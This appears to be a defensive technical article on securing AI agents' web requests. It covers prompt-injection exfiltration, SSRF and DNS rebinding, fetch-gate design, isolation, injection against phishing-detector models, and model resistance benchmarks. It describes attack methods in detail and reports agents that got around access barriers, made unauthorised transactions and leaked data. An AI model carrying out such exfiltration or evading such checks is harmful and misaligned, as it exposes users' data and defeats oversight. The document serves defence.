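The attack became less reliable as the number of options grew. In a preliminary test, the attacker identified the right subject 93.8 percent of the time with four clearly different references, but 50 percent of the time with 16. So log2(N) is only an upper limit, and agents often fall short of it when the options are hard to tell apart. The main test also assumed that the attacker had already placed links on about 2,600 useful pages, which would be difficult on the real web.

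The researchers tested a defence in which the software downloads a fixed number of pages, chosen without using private information, and the agent selects from the local copies. For the refund task, this might mean downloading all of ExampleCorp's help pages instead of only the one about kettles. The website then can't see which page the agent uses. The F1 scores for both questions and profiles fell to 0.39, so the defence removed much of the leak but not all.

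### What caching and limits on repeat visits change

Embrace The Red suggests two smaller measures. The agent's software could keep a copy of each page for a few minutes and reuse it, or it could refuse to visit the same address twice in a session. Suppose an attacker has one fixed address for each letter, and an agent spells out "anna" by visiting them. The attacker's server would receive only the first "a" and the first "n".

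*PatchScout* (2026), a research tool that collects web pages on a given theme, already follows such a rule and never revisits an address within a run. But the rule wouldn't have stopped either letter-by-letter attack, because the agent could spell a whole name without repeating an address. Radware used a different address for each letter in each position, so two "n"s in the same word had different addresses. On Paul's site, each address contained all the letters so far.

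Even with fixed addresses, the order of visits carries information. Ten visits among 36 addresses carry up to 51.7 bits if the agent can repeat addresses. Without repeats, there are 36 × 35 × … × 27 possible sequences, which carry up to 49.7 bits. Banning repeats therefore takes very little capacity from the attacker in theory, but the attacker would have to teach the model a more complicated code than one address per letter. That makes mistakes more likely, as splitting the secret into pieces did in the *Silent Egress* tests.

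Caching works much better if the copy was made before the conversation began, because then the site receives no request. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting in which browsing uses only stored pages and no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The company introduced the setting for organisations in February 2026 and began offering it to personal accounts in June.

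According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting turns off deep research and agent mode, and may leave search results missing or out of date. A stored page can still contain an instruction that distorts the answer, and data may still get out through connected apps. The setting also doesn't restrict network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

An ordinary cache doesn't offer the same protection. Anthropic's fetch tool caches pages to save time and avoid redundant requests, but it still contacts the site when it has no stored copy.

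### Where a request can reach

An address also determines which machine the tool connects to. A fetch tool on a company's server may be able to reach internal systems that are closed to outsiders. An attacker who can choose the address can use the tool to reach them too, a technique called server-side request forgery.

*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) explains how an attacker can reach internal systems through a language model. Suppose ExampleCorp's support agent has a tool that expects an order number but also accepts a web address. A customer's message gets the model to give the tool the address of an internal administration page. The tool requests the page from inside the company's network, where it may be open to any machine.

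Cloud credentials are a particularly valuable target. Many cloud servers can request information about themselves, sometimes including temporary access keys, from a metadata service at the fixed address 169.254.169.254. An outsider can't contact that service directly, but a fetch tool running on the server might be able to. *Exposed by Design* (2026) lists this among the risks of Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which offer tools to agents through a common standard.

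*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examines such a flaw in Markdownify, a working tool whose function for converting web pages to Markdown would fetch addresses it should have refused. *MCP-38* (2026) cites an industry estimate that up to 30 percent of tested MCP servers have flaws of this type.

A read-only tool is still dangerous here because the reply, including any keys it contains, enters the model's context. The agent may then send those keys out in the next address it fetches.

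An attacker can hide the real destination in several ways, each requiring a different check. *Secure URL Fetching*, from the documentation for AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, covers most of them.

A redirect can take a tool that checks only the first address to a site it hasn't checked. The security company Oasis found an "open redirect" on claude.com, a link that began with Claude's genuine domain but forwarded visitors elsewhere. According to Hackread's *Study*, the link was enough to get Google to approve official-looking advertisements. A fetch tool should stop at each redirect and check the new address as strictly as the first. The toolkit does this and also withholds login details when a redirect leads to a different site.

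**Private addresses** are easy to recognise in numerical form, because internet standards reserve certain ranges for internal networks. The toolkit rejects addresses in these ranges, including the range used by the metadata service, and names such as `localhost` that refer to the machine itself. But an attacker can register an ordinary-looking name and set its directory entry to a private address. Checking only the text of the address won't detect this, so the software has to look up the name and check the numerical result.

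**DNS rebinding** defeats a tool that looks up the name twice, once to check it and again to connect. The attacker controls the directory entry for claims-desk.test and can change the answer between the two lookups:

1. The tool looks up claims-desk.test and gets a public address, which passes the check.
2. The attacker changes the entry to 10.0.0.5, a private address.
3. The tool looks up the name again to connect and reaches a machine inside the company's network.

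The remedy is to look up the name once, check every numerical address that the lookup returns, and connect only to an address that passes the check. AI SDK's default checks don't look up names, so developers have to add an optional component to get this protection.

| Route | Check that misses it | Check that stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect from a trusted domain | Checking only the first address | Checking every redirect before following it |
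| Numerical address of an internal machine or credential service | Checking only that the address is valid | Rejecting private and reserved ranges |
| Ordinary name that leads to a private address | Checking only the text of the address | Checking the result of the lookup |
| Name whose lookup changes after the check | Looking up the name again to connect | Connecting to the address already checked |

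A firewall that blocks outgoing connections to private addresses covers the last three routes for every program on the machine, including tools whose developers forgot a check. It doesn't stop a redirect to an attacker's public website.

Some agents have legitimate reasons to use internal pages, such as a company's own handbook. AI SDK lets developers exempt an internal site from these checks, but the exemption covers every page on the site, so the SDK's documentation warns against taking the exempted address from a user or a model. The checks apply only to requests that the developer's own software sends. If the application passes an address to a model provider to fetch, the request leaves from the provider's network, and the developer has to rely on the provider's checks.

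## Checks in the model and checks around the fetch

To defend an agent, developers can train the model to recognise deception and refuse hostile instructions, or they can have other software decide which requests go out and what the agent may do with the replies. The argument for doing both is that some of the risk does not come through the model's reasoning, so it remains however well the model reasons.

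### What better reasoning can't fix

Some checks depend on facts that a model can't get by reasoning. In Mashood and Nabeel's ownership test, models did far better when they had registration records. Similarly, a model can't tell from the name claims-desk.test whether it leads to a machine inside the company's network. An agent could look up such facts but often doesn't, whereas software can do it before every request.

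Any data in a request has already been sent by the time a model reads the page, however sceptically it reads. Protecting that data therefore requires a check before the request, made either outside the model or by a careful model that could decline to send the request.

The stronger reason for using software is that a page's wording can't change its rules. In *Silent Egress*, a list of permitted domains blocked the requests that a page had led the model to make. An attacker can still look for a gap in a fixed rule, such as a permitted domain that forwards data, but can't create one through wording alone. Anthropic points out that attackers get many chances to try their wording on a browser agent, since every page, advertisement, embedded document and script could carry instructions.

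### What a rule can't judge

A fixed rule checks addresses and destinations but can't assess what a page means. It would let through both the false 14-day deadline and the store credit, because they come from ExampleCorp's genuine domain. Catching them requires a system that reads the page and compares it with the request, at present usually a language model.

Models have also become much harder to fool with injected instructions. VentureBeat reports February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen. A single attack succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6 percent without extra defences and 57.1 percent with them. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reported that 2 of 2,800 attempts succeeded in a similar test.

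### Current resistance to injection

The closest thing to a common measure is a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the public competition behind it, in which people wrote injections against leading models. Gray Swan replays a selection of attacks that transferred well between models, so the attackers can't adapt to the model under test. The score is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds in a given scenario.

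| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Defences outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | Standard filters, none specific to injection |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | On |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Unknown |

The figure for Astra comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the other two come from Anthropic's card. The two companies report slightly different numbers of attacks (1,810 and 1,804), so the comparison is close but not exact. Gemini 3.7 Flash isn't Google's newest model, so its score shouldn't be taken as Google's best.

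OpenAI's own test was more favourable, with Astra resisting 99.79 percent of indirect injections, up from 96.23 percent for its predecessor. But OpenAI generates these attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker it also uses in training, so Astra had already been trained on similar attacks. The figure is also an average per query, so it doesn't show how often an attacker who keeps trying would eventually succeed.

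Scores on replayed attacks can change when the attacks change. When Anthropic released Opus 5, The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0 percent within 15 attempts. In the September card, the same model scored 4.8 percent on a version of the test with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. The later test also let safety filters pass some requests to an older model, which may account for part of the rise.

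Attackers who can practise sometimes do far better. For the coding and screen-control tests below, Gray Swan used an automated attacker trained on the same scenarios used in the tests. In the coding tests, it had practised against earlier Claude models. The browsing attacks came from tests on Opus 4.7, and nobody adapted them to Fable 5.1. The table gives the share of successful attempts, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

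| Fable 5.1's task | Attempts per scenario | Attacker | Without injection defences | With them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | Trained on the scenarios | 9.26%, 31 of 40 | 2.05%, 18 of 40 |
| Coding | 200 | Trained longer, on more varied attacks | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Controlling a screen | 200 | Trained on the scenarios | 0.07%, 2 of 14 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 | Not adapted | 2.64%, 10 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 |

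Anthropic calls this a deliberately permissive test, because real attackers seldom know the exact set-up and risk discovery with every attempt. That is a fair reason not to read 56.87 percent as an everyday rate, but a rate of zero is equally hard to interpret. In February, VentureBeat reported no successes in 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a coding environment. By September, the stronger attacker succeeded in about 91 percent of attempts against the newer Opus 5 when its injection defences were off.

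Most of Fable 5.1's failures involved a safety filter that passes requests flagged as possible dangerous cybersecurity work to the older Opus 4.8. In the harder coding test, the filter passed on about 64 percent of requests, and all the successful attacks came through the older model. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The filter may have removed the most aggressive attacks from that group, so this result doesn't show that Fable 5.1 would have resisted every attack. Still, a filter meant to prevent cybersecurity misuse seems to have exposed the agent to attacks.

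According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the next version, Fable 5.2, still passes blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, although such blocks fell by about 60 percent in early testing. New versions also don't always improve every kind of resistance. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's November report of regressions in resistance to jailbreaks. In a jailbreak, the user tries to talk a model out of its rules, so this isn't direct evidence about injection.

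These results are good reason to use a recent model, but outside checks are still needed. Anthropic got its perfect browsing score with "auto mode" on, which inspects text before the model acts on it and separately screens the model's tool calls. And a model that resisted every planted instruction could still believe a false deadline or follow links that reveal what the user is researching.

### A fetch gate as an algorithm

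A fetch gate is software outside the model that allows, restricts or blocks each request before it goes out. No standard defines one. A fairly complete version, together with the checks that follow a fetch, might handle `https://help.example.com/refunds?lang=en` like this:

1. Parse the address. Reject anything other than http or https, and any address with a user name before an @ sign. Use a list of public suffixes to find the registrable domain, example.com.
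2. Check where the address came from. Continue if the user or a search supplied it. If the model recalled it, run a search first. If it came from a fetched page, apply tighter limits in step 4.
3. Check the domain against lists of official and malicious domains, and look up its age. Decide whether to allow the fetch, block it, or restrict it to reading without a login.
4. Limit what the request may send. Remove cookies and login details, refuse an address that the model has built around private data, and cap the number of fetches.
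5. Look up the name. Reject it if any resulting numerical address is private, and otherwise "pin" the connection to an address that has passed, which prevents DNS rebinding.
6. Fetch the page in isolation, using a separate browser or process that can't reach the user's accounts, files or internal network.
7. If the server replies with a redirect, go back to step 1 with the new address. Give up after a few redirects.
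8. Label the returned text with its source and mark it as untrusted before the model receives it.
9. Require separate authority for any sensitive action that follows, such as a payment or a login. The page can't grant it.

Limits on outgoing data have to come before the DNS lookup, because the lookup itself can leak data in a subdomain.

Developers don't have to write all of this themselves. Besides the address checks already described, AI SDK removes cookies from the requests it guards and blocks server-side downloads that redirect from https to unencrypted http.

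| Check | Assumption it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Domain identity | Who owns the domain |
| Source of the address | Domain identity, task fit | A fraudulent site supplied by the user or a search |
| Domain check | Domain identity | New fraudulent domains, hacked sites, strangers' pages on shared platforms |
| Limits on what is sent | None (protects private data) | What the agent's choice of pages reveals |
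| Lookup and pinning | None (protects internal systems) | Hostile servers on the public internet |
| Isolation | None (limits the damage) | False content in the page |
| Redirect checks | Domain identity | A redirect to a stranger's page on an approved domain |
| Labelling | Content integrity, in part | False statements, and instructions the model follows anyway |
| Separate authority | Task fit | A wrong amount or recipient in an approved action |

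Three of the checks exist because a request sends data and reaches machines, and they support none of the three assumptions about the page. An agent would need them even if it judged every page perfectly, which is the best evidence that the fetch itself creates risk.

These checks help least with content integrity. Labelling a page doesn't show that other visitors receive the same one, so an agent about to act on a deadline or an account number from it may also need to fetch the page twice under different identities.

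### Trust zones and other routes to the network

A gate protects only the requests that pass through it. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, a security company's analysis from January 2026, gives a way to find the others. It divides a browser with a built-in agent into four trust zones:

- the chat context, where the agent keeps the conversation and its working state
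- third-party servers, including the one that runs the model
- browsing origins, meaning each website the user visits, with the user's private data there
- the external network, which includes attackers' sites and documents

Each tool moves data between zones. Trail of Bits names four kinds of movement that become violations when nothing controls them:

| Violation | Movement of data | Example |
|---|---|---|
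| INJECTION | External network to chat context | A page adds a false refund rule |
| CTX_IN | Browsing origin to chat context | The agent reads the user's order history |
| REV_CTX_IN | Chat context to browsing origin | The agent logs the user in to an attacker's account |
| CTX_OUT | Chat context to external network | The agent requests an address containing an order number |

An attacker needs only an injection to spread false information. To steal an order history, an attacker typically uses an injection to make the agent read the history (CTX_IN) and then send it out (CTX_OUT). Trail of Bits carried out such thefts against several products, which it doesn't name because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure. The thefts worked because the agents' requests automatically reused the cookies that keep a user logged in. Blocking any one of these steps would have stopped them.

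A gate on the fetch tool stops data from leaving only through that tool. Trail of Bits also got data out through Google Search, by having the agent search for the private data together with unusual words. Google's reporting tool shows site owners which searches led to their site, so the attacker could read the data there. In another test, the agent tried to open a nonexistent subdomain of Wikipedia's domain, which was permitted. The subdomain's name contained the data, so anyone able to watch unencrypted DNS traffic could read it in the lookup. On Instagram, an agent with access to the chat could send the stolen details as a message.

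An agent that can run code may have an even easier way around the fetch tool's checks, since a short program can make its own requests. An agent may also try to get around them without an attacker's prompting. OpenAI tested how models respond to barriers such as "access denied" errors, in mostly low-stakes office tasks with the outer safeguards off. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64 percent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19 percent. An agent whose fetch tool refuses an address might therefore try another tool just to finish the task.

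Developers can also overlook some of the requests their own software makes. In AI SDK, guarding requests to a model provider doesn't guard file downloads, which have a separate setting, or custom tools, which need their own protection. A firewall at the network boundary covers all of these, but not requests that a model provider or a messaging app makes from its own servers.

### Isolation and what it costs

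Trail of Bits' simplest remedy is to run the agent's tools in a separate browser that shares no cookies, history or stored data with the user's own. The agent can then read ExampleCorp's public refund rules but can't see the user's orders. If it needs the account to file the claim, the user has to log in again there. This is inconvenient, but it shows the user that the agent is gaining access to the account.

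A more ambitious proposal adapts the browser's same-origin policy, which restricts how a script from one site can read another site's data. An origin is a combination of scheme, host name and port. The agent's software would record the origin of every page or file that had entered the context:

- With no origins on the list, the agent can make requests freely.
- With one, it can make requests only to that origin.
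- With two or more, it can't make any, because nobody can tell which one influenced the model.

The rule blocks a page on claims-desk.test from steering the agent to another site, but it also blocks ordinary work. Under the usual definition, help.example.com and example.com are different origins, so an agent that had read the refund rules on one couldn't open the claim form on the other. Trail of Bits would also count a web search as bringing in several origins, which, read literally, would stop the agent from opening any of the results. The proposal suits an assistant that works on one site at a time much better than one that does research.

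A design called CaMeL, which Trail of Bits also recommends, tracks data more finely. One model plans the task from the user's request alone, while a second model with no tools reads the untrusted pages. Tags record where each piece of data came from and who may receive it, and software checks the tags before any tool runs. The software could then let an order number go only to ExampleCorp, even after the agent had read pages from a dozen sites. Trail of Bits describes the approach as still in its research phase.

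### A checker that reads the page can be fooled too

A fixed rule can't judge meaning, so a developer might add a second language model to decide whether each page is fraudulent. But the attacker writes the page and can include text addressed to the checker. *Clouding the Mirror* (Koide, Nakano and Chiba, 2026) tested this in February with models used to detect phishing.

They built imitation login pages for ten well-known brands and wrote 25 injected messages. They put each message in eight places on each page, such as the title, a comment in the code, or text nearly the same colour as the background, which gave 2,000 pages. Each model received the page's code, a screenshot and the address, whose domain was a meaningless string of letters. Without an injection, every model recognised the pages as phishing in all trials.

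The researchers compared a short prompt, a detailed prompt based on earlier work, and their own defence, InjectDefuser. InjectDefuser puts the page between unpredictable delimiters and marks it as untrusted, gives the model the brand's known domains and the address split into parts, and rejects answers in the wrong format.

| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prompt | InjectDefuser |
|---|---|---|---|
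| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 76.2% | 26.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 75.6% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 55.4% | 36.7% |

The figures are attack success rates. The most effective messages claimed that the page was part of a university course, a research project or security training, rather than giving the model an order. With the short prompt, they worked 58.3 percent of the time on GPT-5 and 97.3 percent on Grok 4 Fast. A checker can't confirm such a claim from the page, and it shouldn't need to, because an agent shouldn't enter a password even in a real training exercise.

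Koide and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the model failed to answer "phishing", including when it refused to answer or returned text that the software couldn't read. That is reasonable for an automated detector, which would give no warning in those cases. A fetch gate can instead block any page that doesn't get a valid verdict. An attacker would then gain nothing by breaking the checker, but if the checker often broke on legitimate pages, the gate would block those too.

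Attacks succeeded 20.0 percent of the time against GPT-5 with the short prompt even when the page was unchanged and the message was only in the address's subdomain, path, parameters or fragment. InjectDefuser reduced this to zero. A checker that reads only addresses, such as URLGuard, is therefore less exposed than one that reads pages, but it still reads text that the attacker chose.

InjectDefuser did less well on 25 real phishing sites to which the researchers added injections in nine ways. Attacks succeeded 8.9 percent of the time against GPT-5 and 48.0 percent against Llama 4. All four models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, which would probably resist more of these messages. In practice, software should first apply the checks that don't read attacker-written prose, and a model's approval shouldn't override a failed check.

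### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose an agent's operator installs a check that catches 95 percent of hostile addresses and wrongly flags only 1 percent of honest ones. Assume also that 1 address in 1,000 is hostile. Out of 100,000 addresses:

- 100 are hostile, and the check catches 95 of them.
- 99,900 are honest, and the check flags 999 of them.

The check raises 1,094 alarms, of which 95 are right:

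95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 8.7 percent

About 9 percent of the alarms are therefore correct, even though the check classifies 99 percent of addresses correctly. Honest addresses are so much more common that a small error rate among them produces most of the alarms.

The result depends heavily on the assumed share of hostile addresses. If it were 1 in 100, about 49 percent of the alarms would be right. With the share at the original 1 in 1,000, cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent would have almost the same effect. An operator can't do much about how many hostile sites exist, but can raise their share among the addresses checked by running the check only on riskier fetches, such as those to unfamiliar domains that ask for a login.

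The assumed error rates are close to measured ones. With InjectDefuser, GPT-5 missed 8.9 percent of the doctored real phishing pages and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of 250 ordinary but little-known websites. If 1 address in 1,000 were hostile, about 7 percent of GPT-5's alarms would be right. Gemma 3 wrongly flagged 25.2 percent of the ordinary websites, so only about 0.3 percent of its alarms would be right.

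### How small risks add up

An agent that fetches many pages can face a substantial total risk even if each page is very unlikely to cause harm. If each fetch has a probability p of causing harm and the fetches are independent, the chance of at least one harmful fetch in n is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each fetch has a 0.1 percent chance of causing harm, the chance of harm at least once in 500 independent fetches is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39 percent. A gate that prevented 95 percent of the harm would reduce the risk per fetch to 0.005 percent and the risk across all 500 to about 2.5 percent.

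Assuming that fetches are independent simplifies the calculation, but the assumption is often wrong. If all 500 fetches went to the same site, and that site were either always harmful or never harmful, the total risk would stay at 0.1 percent. However the fetches are related, the total risk can't exceed 50 percent, which is 500 times the risk of one fetch. The first coding test on Fable 5.1 also shows that some situations are much safer than others, even under repeated attack. If every attempt had independently had a 9.26 percent chance of success, 200 attempts would almost certainly have broken all 40 scenarios, but 9 were never broken.

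The same kind of dependence can weaken a gate. A gate that misses a fraudulent domain once will probably miss it every time, so repeating the check adds little. A check that uses different evidence is more likely to help.

### Blocked sites, delays and ignored warnings

Over those 500 fetches, a check with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would wrongly block about five legitimate pages. For a research task, the agent can usually find another source, but it may have no alternative if the page is the only official claim form. The businesses whose pages are wrongly blocked will often be new or little known.

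Thorough checks also take time. In Koide and colleagues' test, GPT-5 took an average of 14.65 seconds to judge a website, including 3.08 seconds for InjectDefuser. At that rate, checking 500 sites one after another would take about two hours. Comparing a domain with a list takes a tiny fraction of the time, so it makes sense to run quick checks like this on every request and call a model only when they leave real doubt.

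Asking the user in cases of doubt would produce ten false warnings out of eleven in the worked example, enough to teach people to click through them all. Trail of Bits has a similar worry about showing users the exact text that goes to the model. This would expose hidden instructions, but few people will read a long document before approving it, and the review can turn into "security theater".

A gate can avoid many of these questions by restricting a doubtful fetch instead of interrupting the user. For example, the agent could read an unfamiliar refund guide in isolation, with no login and no private data in the request. The remaining questions would be rare enough to deserve the user's attention and would concern things a person can judge, such as whether to pay a named company a stated amount.

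In tests in simulated workplaces, OpenAI gave its models a policy on when to stop and get the user's approval. With the policy, unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0 to 7.4 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8 to 4.3 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Data leaks fell from 14.1 to 8.8 percent for Sol but went from 4.3 to 4.5 percent for Astra. The policy was an instruction, so the model still had to notice when it applied. Software that held every payment until the user approved it wouldn't depend on the model noticing.
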